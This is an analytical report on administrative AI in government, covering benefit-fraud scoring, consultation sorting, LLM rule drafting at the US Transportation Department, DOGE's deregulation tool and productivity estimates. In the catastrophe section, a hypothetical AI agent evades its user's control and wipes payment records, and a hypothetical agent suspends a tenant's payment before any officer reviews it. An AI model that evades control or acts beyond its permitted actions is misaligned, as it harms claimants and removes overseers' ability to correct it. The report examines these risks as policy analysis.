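# Administrative AI in government: what it will do in the next few years and whether it poses catastrophic risks

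## What administrative AI is and what would count as a catastrophe

Administrative AI is the use of artificial intelligence for the office work of government, such as taking in forms, searching files, answering letters, summarising consultations, working out who qualifies for a benefit, scoring claims for possible fraud and drafting rules. The term excludes weapons and policing. Much of this work has run on computers for decades, but software that reads and writes ordinary language is newer, as is software that carries out a task over many steps by itself.

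People disagree about whether administrative AI could cause a catastrophe, partly because they disagree about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "catastrophe". Some argue that it cannot, because it only processes information and replaces clerks. Critics answer that its wrongful decisions can affect hundreds of thousands of people, or that a government that no longer needs its own staff becomes harder to restrain.

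### What a bureaucracy does

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of bureaucracy in *Bureaucracy* (1921). Each office has fixed duties and limited powers. Higher offices supervise lower ones, so a citizen can appeal a decision upwards. Staff work from written files that the office keeps, and apply general rules that a trained person can learn. Weber contrasted this with older forms of rule, in which a ruler governed through courtiers and settled matters by granting individual privileges. In a bureaucracy of the kind Weber described, a benefits office applies a general rule about tenants to one tenant's file and records the result.

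A person must also remain answerable for what administrative AI produces. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that democratic bureaucracies get their legitimacy from lines of responsibility that run from each official up to elected politicians. Those lines hold because officials care about promotion, dismissal and, in extreme cases, prison, whereas software has no such stake. Schmitz and Bryson think agencies can use AI and still keep people responsible, and they attribute failures to do so to bad design rather than to AI itself.

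Rules do not settle every case, however. Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to judge how a rule applies to a case, and the political scientist Michael Lipsky made it central to the study of government in 1980. Lipsky's "street-level bureaucrats" are the public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have real latitude in handing out benefits or penalties. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) quotes his claim that the routines and shortcuts they invent under pressure of work "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

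There are two reasons to doubt that better rules could remove the need for judgement. First, any official category leaves out detail that may matter to somebody. Second, officials must choose between aims that cannot be measured on a common scale. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre on free speech and technology, gives the example of the War Production Board, the American wartime agency that had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. No formula settles such a choice, and the essay argues that AI does not supply one.

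Officials can also use discretion unfairly. Dutch officials once gave women smaller student grants because, they reasoned, women could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for a degree. Still, having staff with different consciences helps beyond individual cases, because some of them will question or report an improper instruction. Schmitz and Bryson warn that widespread use of AI could reduce this diversity.

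### Where the discretion went

Bovens and Zouridis use the Dutch student grants office as one of two cases to trace how computers affected officials' discretion. At first, officials knew many of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. Each automated step forced the office to standardise the step before it, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that staff only typed in forms. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students could enter their own data, the typing jobs began to disappear too, leaving what they call a system-level bureaucracy, made up of designers, managers, a help desk and a few lawyers to handle objections.

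Speeding fines, the other case, changed in the same way, but faster. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

The discretion moved to the people who turn statutes into software, who decide once for everybody what a vague term means and which databases to connect. An administrative court rejected the reading of the student travel-expense rules that designers had built into the grants system, but few such choices ever come before a judge. Bovens and Zouridis saw a gain in automation, since a program cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. They also saw a new kind of arbitrariness, because a system can be too rigid to recognize an unusual case. They confined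 their claim to large "decision-making factories" and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) cites work from 2007 which found that front-line staff in such agencies kept some freedom of choice, but now out of their managers' sight.

### Four ways of handling one form

"AI in government" covers several kinds of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what they allow people to do, such as inspect the logic or contest a result, into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. Glass-box and black-box systems both learn patterns from past cases, but an expert can read the pattern only in a glass-box system. Both typically give an official a score or a label, so this report groups them as statistical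 scoring. The general-purpose systems that matter most for paperwork are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can read and write language. This report therefore uses four categories: fixed rules, statistical scoring, LLMs and AI agents.

A retired tenant filling in a form for housing benefit, a British payment towards rent, might report her rent, her pension and some savings, and that a grandson has moved into the spare room.

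A fixed-rule program runs her entries through tests that programmers wrote in advance to determine whether her savings are under the limit, how much of her pension counts, and whether the grandson reduces the award. It then calculates a weekly amount, and the same entries always produce the same amount. An auditor can in principle trace a mistake to a line of code or a wrong entry, though thousands of interacting rules can make this impractical. Fixed-rule programs can still cause harm. Rystrøm and colleagues point to benefit platforms in Florida, Texas and California, whose failures typically came from wrongly coded rules rather than machine learning, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts using simple arithmetic.

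Statistical scoring starts from past claims. Britain's welfare ministry does this in earnest, and the Department for Work and Pensions' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative* (2021) explains the method to local councils, which administer the benefit. One set of equations estimates how likely an award is to end or to shrink, and another estimates the size of the cut. The inputs include age, gender, savings, type of tenancy and the number of other adults in the home. The expected reduction is then:

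(probability that the award ends × current award) + (probability that it shrinks × expected cut)

In an invented example, a £110 award with a 4% chance of ending and a 10% chance of being cut by £20 has an expected reduction of £4.40 plus £2.00, or £6.40. The department also scored every live claim in the country for how likely it was to change, ranked the claims and marked the top 400,000 for councils to review.

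A claim can score high without being fraudulent. Tenants in supported accommodation scored high because their awards were large and two to three times more likely to end. The department had justified the scheme with a pilot in which two out of three high-risk cases involved a wrong payment, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), a post by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the official figures. But in three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, as The Guardian reported in *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

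The remaining two steps are hypothetical. An LLM could read the tenant's covering letter and bank statements, summarise them for a council officer and draft a reply asking for proof of the grandson's income. Its output is prose, which nobody can check against a formula. If the officer asks why the summary describes the tenant's savings as "unclear", the model will generate a fluent reason, but Rystrøm and colleagues note that such explanations may not reflect what produced the text. The council did not train the model and can inspect very little of it. The officer can, however, read the draft before it goes out.

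An AI agent is usually an LLM with software tools attached. Told to complete the review, it might look up the pension in another department's records, change the income field, run the fixed-rule program to get a new amount, suspend payment while a query is open and post the notice. By the time an officer sees the file, the tenant may already have lost a payment and received the notice. Supervision therefore has to happen while the agent works, and the question becomes which actions it is allowed to take.

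These differences limit what we can learn from experience so far. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 heavily cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. They could not tell what kind of system 50 of the papers covered. Eleven dealt with general-purpose systems and none with agents. Selecting papers by citation count favours older work, so the review will have missed some newer studies, but most of the evidence on public-sector automation clearly concerns systems that apply rules or produce scores. We can learn from it how offices behave around machines, but we need further argument to infer what an agent would do.

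### Decision support and automated decisions

The same kind of system can be used to support an official's decision or to automate it. In decision support, software informs or recommends, and an official formally decides. An automated decision takes effect without an official judging the individual case.

British housing-benefit scoring is decision support, while Dutch child-benefit and tax systems decided most cases themselves, and none of them required an LLM. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) confirms that councils still receive a risk score for every live claim. Officers need not take cases in score order and may use local knowledge to choose the next one, but they must look at the evidence before they change an award. In the Netherlands, Zouridis and colleagues report that a computer decided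 77% of child-benefit applications in 2014, and that computers also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials took the cases with fraud flags, foreign elements or missing data.

The line is less firm than it looks. The Dutch grants officials of the early 1980s were formally responsible for every award, but in practice they pressed a button. Bovens and Zouridis also cite a finding from 2000 that most errors arose where an expert system covered only part of the job, because civil servants relied on it for the rest. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is usually called automation bias. An official's signature is weak evidence that a person made the decision. It matters more whether the official had the time, information and authority to reach a different answer.

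### What would count as a catastrophe

Researchers on global risk tend to count only very large harms as catastrophes. In their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify and 10,000 deaths would not, but they deliberately left the exact threshold vague. A benefits agency could make harmful errors for years and still fall far short of a catastrophe by this definition.

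California law sets a far lower number and then adds conditions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as the first American statute on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of three things:

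- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Most administrative harm does not meet these conditions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes fixed rules and the housing-benefit equations. A million mistaken refusals spread over several years are hard to call a single incident, and a clerk who refuses a claim by mistake has not committed theft. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", with no matching exception for states or cities. Legislators wrote it for companies that build models and never meant it to cover administrative harm, so it would be unfair to fault it for that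 omission.

A third approach defines a catastrophe as a society's lasting loss of control over its government, regardless of how many people die. Someone could seize power, or people could lose influence slowly as AI replaces the staff on whom institutions once depended, which is known as gradual disempowerment. This definition fits the subject best, since governments act through administration. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can tell in advance whether a loss of control will be permanent, and many regimes that looked permanent have fallen.

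The three definitions measure different things. Severity is how badly a harm affects each person. Spread is how many people or offices it reaches, and whether it reaches them at the same time. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it, and how soon. Needless benefit reviews are mild, widespread and soon over. A wrongly stopped payment may affect one household, and the council can repay the money, though perhaps not before the tenant has lost her home. Death tolls combine severity with spread. Loss of political control depends mainly on reversibility, and it could begin with changes that hurt nobody very much.

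Three imagined events show how far the verdict depends on the choice:

| Imagined event | 10 million deaths | SB 53 | Lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scoring system wrongly cuts off two million claimants; courts restore the payments four years later | No | No | No |
| A state agency's AI agent, built on a frontier model, evades its user's control and wipes payment records; 60 people die | No | Yes | No |
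| A leader who has lost an election keeps governing through AI systems that carry out every order; nobody dies | No | No | Yes, if it lasts |

A sensible definition for government offices is that a risk is catastrophic if it threatens mass death or a lasting loss of society's control over its government. By this definition, the case of the two million claimants in the first row is not a catastrophe. It would still be among the worst failures in the history of any welfare state, and a government concerned only with catastrophes would have no reason to prevent it.

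## What the systems do in government offices

Most administrative AI handles one or two steps of a longer process that ends with an official's signature. The steps it handles, and how much the signing official can still see, differ a good deal between a benefits claim, a public consultation and a regulation.

### A benefits claim

The claim in the table below is a composite, because agencies automate different steps. AI is already used for several of them. The Brookings think tank's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) studies the lists that American agencies publish of their own AI. It counts 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing. The Department of Veterans Affairs lists a voice bot for its call centres, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*,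 and agencies also report software that verifies identity.

| Step | What goes in | What the system does | What comes out | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A phone call or online form | A voice bot or chatbot asks the questions and checks identity | A case file | Nobody |
| Document extraction | Photographs of a pension letter and bank statements | Software finds names, dates and amounts | Fields in a database | Nobody, though a clerk may look at doubtful readings |
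| Eligibility check | Those fields | A fixed-rule program applies the law, and a scoring system may mark the claim for review | An amount, a refusal or a query | A benefits officer, or nobody if the decision is automated |
| Letter | The result and the reasons for it | A template or an LLM supplies the wording | A notice with a deadline for appeal | The agency, in whose name it goes out |
| Appeal | The claimant's objection and the file | An LLM may summarise the file | Papers for the reviewer | An official, then a tribunal or judge |

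Extraction matters more than it seems to, because small error rates add up over a long form. Suppose, for illustration, that the software reads each field correctly 99% of the time and a claim has ten fields. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so about one claim in ten enters the eligibility check with an error. A lost decimal point could turn a weekly pension of £187.50 into one of £18,750. A range check would catch that error, but it might miss £187.50 misread as £787.50. The eligibility program would then apply the law correctly to the wrong pension, and the claimant would receive a clearly written letter explaining the refusal.

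The claimant is in the best position to catch the mistake, because she knows her own pension. An officer who sees only the database fields has nothing to compare them with, so agencies can help by displaying the photograph beside the field. A reviewer handling an appeal also needs the original documents, because an LLM's summary of the file would probably repeat the wrong figure from it.

### A public consultation

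The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult to sort the public's comments on government plans. Britain holds around 500 public consultations a year and spends an estimated £20 million processing them, according to the government's page on the tool, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. Consult's first live test, on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, was in February 2025, according to the UK government's *innovation and prototyping* page, part of its roadmap for digital services.

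The public submitted written answers to six open questions. Consult proposed themes for the answers, and Scottish officials checked and refined the themes. Consult then sorted the responses into them. National Technology News' *Scottish government trials AI tool in live consultation* reported that experts reviewed every response by hand because this was the first live use. Officials received the results in a dashboard they could filter and search. Ministers are accountable for the government's conclusions, which in this case helped to shape a bill. DSIT names the incubator's director as the tool's responsible owner.

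French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, compared Consult's sorting with the reviewers' and arrived at an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers agreed with, and recall is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool had found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If Consult had attached 100 labels and the reviewers had also ended up with 100, a score of 0.76 would mean that 76 of them matched.

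The reviewers changed Consult's themes for 40% of responses, but the ranking of themes from most to least common barely changed, because errors in different directions tend to cancel out. The ranking is good enough for learning what most people worry about, but less useful for finding the one nurse who has noticed that a proposed licence would clash with her professional registration.

The score may also slightly overstate the tool's performance, because the reviewers appear to have started from Consult's labels rather than assigning their own from scratch. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives the median review time as 23 seconds, which is short enough that reviewers could easily have deferred to the tool's labels (automation bias).

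A later trial compared Consult with two separate groups of experts. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector in about two hours, for about £240, or half a penny each. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This does not make Consult better than the experts, because where the groups differed it could match either of them, whereas each group could match only the other. The 55% figure does mean that the experts had no single correct sorting.

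DSIT promises only that officials will always review the themes and the sorting through the dashboard, whereas in Scotland every response was read. Checking all the water responses at 23 seconds each would take one person about 320 hours, or eight working weeks. Most departments will presumably check a sample, which seems reasonable if they look most carefully at the responses that fit no theme.

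American agencies have begun to use similar tools on public comments about proposed rules. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), a page from the Society of Environmental Journalists, excerpts an August 2026 Bloomberg article about two such agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has a generative AI tool that classifies each commenter as supporting a rule, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

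Sentiment is an odd thing to measure in a rulemaking, because an agency must respond to significant comments however few people make them, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency does not. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) thinks an agency may struggle to validate an LLM's summary of a large comment record without reading the record again. Ascher suggests trying the tool on past rulemakings, where the agency already has its own analysis to compare with the summary.

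### A regulation

A federal agency that wants a new rule usually begins by writing a notice of proposed rulemaking. The notice has a preamble, which gives the agency's reasons, and the regulatory text, which will enter the Code of Federal Regulations and bind people. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the more important drafts. The agency then publishes the notice, takes comments, answers them and issues a final rule signed by an official. Anyone the rule harms can usually challenge it in court. All this can take months or years.

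In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how it hoped to speed up drafting rules. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported the plan based on department records and interviews with six employees. A rule writer gives a topic to the department's version of Gemini, Google's LLM, and gets back a draft notice. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January that producing a draft this way should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. One employee said the presenter in December told staff that Gemini would do 80% to 90% of the work and they would do the rest. Another employee took this to mean that their job would be to proofread.

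In the demonstration, the presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part people have to obey. Three attendees said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations (false statements an LLM makes up) because staff would deal with them.

Models have improved since then, and a newer one may well supply the missing text. Omissions inside the text are harder to deal with. A proofreader can look up a citation that is on the page, but she won't notice that a draft on gas pipelines leaves out a type of valve unless she already knows about the valve. The department has been losing people with that kind of knowledge. Since President Trump returned to office, its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by nearly 4,000, and the losses include more than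 100 lawyers. Its rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, so an omission could kill people.

There is still a good case for using LLMs in this work. Ascher, who is sharply critical of the department's plan, thinks even current models could help with a large amount of substantive work by reviewing the literature, setting out competing views, arguing against a proposal and tidying the prose. A future administration may also inherit a long list of tasks and too few people to do them. Ascher's rule is that an agency should not use an LLM where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the analysis. For example, a lawyer can check whether a draft fits the holding of one named case, but checking that it fits all relevant precedent is much harder.

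By that test, the 20 minutes hardly matter, because an agency can responsibly issue rules only as fast as its staff can check them. Thirty days might be enough for a small correction to an existing rule, but it seems too short for a new safety standard unless the checking becomes a formality. ProPublica quotes Zerzan from meeting notes as saying "We want good enough," which is not reassuring on this point.

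The courts are the other obstacle. Federal law requires agencies to reason their way to a rule, and former officials told Bloomberg that judges may overturn rules in which AI played a part. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar worry, that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. The objection is strongest where the model's judgement replaces the agency's. If officials work out the reasons for a rule themselves and use Gemini only to word the preamble, they can defend those reasons as usual.

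It is unclear how far the plan has gone. A department employee told ProPublica that AI had helped draft one aviation rule, which the department had not yet published. Zerzan called the department "the point of the spear" for the whole government. Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one said the phrase was marketing.

### Finding rules to repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in early 2025, had a bigger plan to remove federal regulations. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a DOGE presentation it had obtained about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool"; Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes the report at length. The tool would review about 200,000 regulations and identify those that the law no longer required. DOGE expected to cut about 100,000. Agencies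 had until 1 September to draw up their lists, which DOGE thought would take under four weeks, as Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* notes. DOGE planned to finish by 20 January 2026.

Documents that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained from the housing department describe the steps in the review. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a version of the tool called SweetREX, after Christopher Sweet, the DOGE associate who created it. *FAR from the APA*, a post on the legal blog Notice & Comment, adds that Sweet was an economics undergraduate and that SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini. SweetREX recommends whether to keep each housing regulation, delete it or delete part of it. Lawyers review the recommendations, and agency staff make the final decision.

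Officials formally stayed in charge, but DOGE's instructions made elimination "the default case" and required anyone who disagreed to write a reason in a spreadsheet, which made agreeing easier. According to DOGE, the tool had already helped to complete decisions on 1,083 sections of housing regulation in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day. Staff who disputed many of its proposals could easily have fallen behind. They were in much the same position as the Dutch student grants officials, except that SweetREX was proposing which rules to abolish rather than applying them.

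The recommendations were sometimes wrong. One housing employee told the Post that in a couple of places the tool had misread the wording and wrongly flagged a regulation as going beyond its statute. Somebody who knew the statute caught those errors. The time savings that DOGE advertised also look doubtful. DOGE estimated that lawyers and policy staff needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments (which works out to 1.3 seconds per comment), and that SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks, even for rules the department was rushing.

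DOGE claimed that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that polices lenders. At the housing department, a person familiar with the documents could not tell whether SweetREX had led to the repeal of a single rule. To repeal a rule, an agency generally has to give notice, take comments and state its reasons, just as it does to make one, so a list of rules to delete is only a first step. Nicholas Bagley, an administrative law expert at the University of Michigan, told the Post that the administration's attempts to get around those steps generally "don't stick".

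### How much AI the US government reports

The fullest count of government AI comes from the United States, where agencies report their AI uses to the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, up from 710 in 2023. Estimates of the growth from 2024 to 2025 differ, with news reports putting it at 105% and Brookings at 69%.

Both figures start from the same 2025 total but use different totals for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757. Brookings doesn't give its total, but it reports that 351 uses made up 16.5% of the 2024 inventory, which implies about 2,130. The larger number probably includes agencies that filed late. NASA also accounts for much of the growth, having gone from 18 uses to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports NASA's explanation that it had included research projects it previously left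 out, and had not made any major change in how it used AI. Without NASA, growth falls to about 50%.

| Basis | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Executive | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Brookings | about 2,130 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Brookings, leaving out NASA | about 2,110 | 3,186 | about 51% |

Even the 51% figure partly reflects better record-keeping. Brookings notes that the budget office clarified its instructions in both years, and that some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as separate uses of AI.

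Much of what the inventory lists is not yet in regular use. Among uses whose stage Brookings could determine, nearly 60% were pilots or at an earlier stage, about 9% had been retired, and roughly 30% were in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a higher figure, 1,818 or about half, because it counts pilots together with deployed systems.

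Science was the most common category in 2025, largely because of NASA. Administrative functions came second, followed by information technology, law enforcement, and health and medicine. Many entries have no category, so the order is only approximate. The categories also don't match the everyday meaning of office work. The Department of Justice reports 170 uses that support law enforcement, but some of those may consist of searching and summarising documents. Clerical work is not always politically neutral, either. The health department's agency for children and families has two tools for finding job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes.

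The health department, NASA and the departments of Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice account for just over half of the reported uses. The health department has the most, with 447. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these.

The count is a poor measure of how many people a system affects. A NASA research project and a benefits system with millions of claimants each take up one line, so the Social Security Administration's 17 benefits and service uses could easily matter more to the public than NASA's 425. An office chatbot can also take up one line, however many employees use it. Eric Ueland, a senior official at the budget office, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more.

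Private companies supply much of this software. Most entries don't say who developed the system, but among the roughly 1,600 that do, contractors had a part in about 63% of all systems and 72% of those in full deployment. Brookings suggests that agencies may be getting better at building their own systems, so that newer projects are more often in-house, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to get them working at full scale. Versions of Microsoft's Copilot appear in 102 uses, and Anthropic's Claude appears in 25. The administration has since ordered agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

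The inventory also has large gaps. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not report to it, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. Brookings notes that the inventory does not account for AI that DOGE deployed, and the housing department's list has no entry for SweetREX. The inventory also excludes state governments, which run food assistance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. It is still more detailed than anything most governments publish.

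### What Albania and South Korea have built

A grand title is a poor guide to what an AI system does. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a cabinet minister responsible for public procurement. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on government tenders and make them free of corruption.

At the time of the announcement, Diella's proven function was helping people find services and obtain official documents. It had done this since January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The president's decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human was still legally accountable for Diella's work.

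Awarding tenders would be a much bigger job. Somebody would have to choose the criteria and their weights, enter the bids, and handle complaints from companies that lost. An AI system might make it harder to bribe the official who scores the bids. It would not stop an official from writing the criteria to suit a friend, and it could make the result look more impartial than it was.

South Korea's announcements are more modest, but there too the first product does less than the term "agentic AI" suggests. The science ministry has set up an in-house team of young officials, called AI Sapiens, to develop agentic AI for administrative work. The agent it has already deployed is in practice a press-cuttings service. According to Global Government Forum, it searches social media and other sources for news about AI, and the ministry passes the analysis to relevant agencies every morning. The ministry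 also wants AI to produce summary tables for budget requests, help with travel expense claims and draft minutes of meetings. It is moving away from outside suppliers, whereas in the United States most systems in full deployment involve a contractor.

Consult is closer to policy than Diella, which began by helping citizens obtain documents, or the Korean agent, which collects news. It affects what ministers hear from the public about a law they are about to write.

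### Agents planned for 2027 to 2029

Governments often talk about AI agents but rarely give firm dates for deploying them. South Korea's science ministry plans to "develop agentic AI and deploy it in administrative settings", according to Global Government Forum, which gives no year. In the United States, the Transportation Department already uses agentic AI to work on public comments. Justin Ubert, who heads a cybersecurity and operations division in the department's transit agency, predicted at a conference in January 2026 that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", according to ProPublica.

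Government budgeting is one reason for the lack of dates. Brookings notes that the American budget process starts a year and a half before the financial year it covers. Agencies will have to start planning in spring 2027 for the year that begins in October 2028. They would be requesting money to run agents on models that do not exist yet. Many will find it easier to wait and buy whatever is on the market, which is how office chatbots spread.

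The lack of published plans is weak evidence that agents will arrive slowly, because a supplier can add agent features to software an office already uses, and the office may not think of this as a new deployment. Announced deadlines are also a poor guide to timing, as DOGE's target of January 2026 showed.

In September 2026 the US housing department (HUD) was preparing to start using AI at the end of the month to analyse every cheque its grant recipients write, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Human auditors generally check only a sample of payments because they don't have time to check them all. Housing and technology experts worried that the department might use the tool for political ends and that small organisations would suffer most. A small charity, for example, may have only one part-time bookkeeper to answer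 the department's questions. If the department later connected such a tool to the system that releases grant money, the software could hold back a payment before any official had looked at the cheque.

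## How much administrative work AI could take over, and how fast

Estimates of how much office work AI could do are much larger than any saving governments have measured. Part of the gap arises because the estimates cover tasks that software could perform in principle, while most of the measurements come from staff who used a chatbot for a few months and then guessed how much time it had saved them.

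### The Turing estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem et al., 2024), by a team led by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The team started from a list of 377 online services that civil servants maintain, from urgent passports to council tax challenges. These services handle about 965 million transactions a year, but more than 600 million of those are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, which need no official. The team therefore excluded services that only supply information, along with some it could not classify. The remaining 201 services, which handle 143 million transactions a year, require somebody to make a decision, such as whether to grant a visa.

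To score a service, a researcher read its web page, worked out what officials would have to do to complete a request, and matched those steps to an international list of 193 work tasks. Labour economists class such tasks as routine if they follow explicit rules and non-routine if they need judgement or personal contact. The score is:

automatability = routine tasks ÷ all tasks

A service with eight tasks, six of them routine, scores 0.75, which is the threshold the team took from earlier research for calling a service highly automatable. Of the 201 services, 149 reached it, including every service at the two driving agencies. Those 149 services accounted for 84% of the transactions. Appeals against immigration decisions had one of the lowest scores.

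The team then asked what would happen if AI saved one minute on each highly automatable transaction:

143 million × 0.84 = about 120 million minutes, or 2 million hours

2 million hours ÷ (36.4 hours a week × 46.5 weeks) = about 1,180 person-years

Straub and colleagues round this to 1,200. The UK government counted 516,150 full-time-equivalent civil servants in March 2025, so the saving is about 0.2% of the workforce. Nobody measured the one minute saved per transaction, which is only an illustration. At ten minutes per transaction, the saving would be nearly 12,000 person-years, or 2.3% of the workforce. The 84% figure that people tend to quote is compatible with either saving.

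The method probably overstates the opportunity in one respect, because the team could not tell how much of the work computers already do. It also understates the opportunity by leaving out some work. It counts about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on the roughly 1.4 million existing awards. It excludes local councils, the health service and the police, as well as work that does not begin with a member of the public, such as briefing a minister. Two other choices could make the result too high or too low. The researchers gave every task equal weight, so filing a form counts as much as assessing a complicated one, and they did not ask the officials who do the work.

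The split between routine and non-routine tasks is also outdated. It comes from research on older software, which could only follow explicit rules, whereas LLMs can do a good deal of writing and analysis that economists would have called non-routine. Straub and colleagues anticipated this and separately assessed 20 services below the threshold, judging that 14 had medium potential for generative AI and one had high potential. A similar exercise today would presumably find more work that AI could do.

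### What the Copilot trials measured

Britain has also tried to measure time savings directly, mostly in trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an LLM assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. The largest trial gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations for the last three months of 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a working day.

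That number comes from a survey towards the end of the trial, in which 7,115 users picked a band for their daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the results. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving. There was no comparison group. Only 2% of respondents had not used Copilot at all, while around a fifth of licence holders were inactive in a typical 30-day period, so people who liked Copilot were probably more likely to reply.

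DSIT nevertheless announced that the savings were equivalent to giving 1,130 people a full year back. Crediting all 20,000 licence holders with 13 saved days each and dividing by a 230-day working year gives the same figure. If DSIT calculated it this way, the total includes people who hardly opened the tool.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave Copilot to 3,549 head-office staff in a trial from October 2024 to March 2025. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey answers from 1,716 users with those from 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group makes this a better design than a survey of users alone, but the department did not assign licences at random or survey anyone before the trial, and the estimate still relies on what people reported.

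The 19 minutes is also hard to interpret. It is an average over the eight tasks rather than their total, so it doesn't measure the same thing as the earlier 26 minutes. The estimates for each task range from 9 minutes a day for meeting summaries to 26 for searching, and they add up to 155 minutes. That total is difficult to believe, especially as only 30% of users, when asked directly, put their total daily saving above one hour.

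The estimate also depends heavily on how the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI. Before the adjustment it was only 10 to 12 minutes, and afterwards it was 19. The department suggests that it rose because enthusiasts would otherwise spend longer on these tasks. That may be right, but the department asked about interest in AI after people had been using Copilot for months, and using it could have changed their answers.

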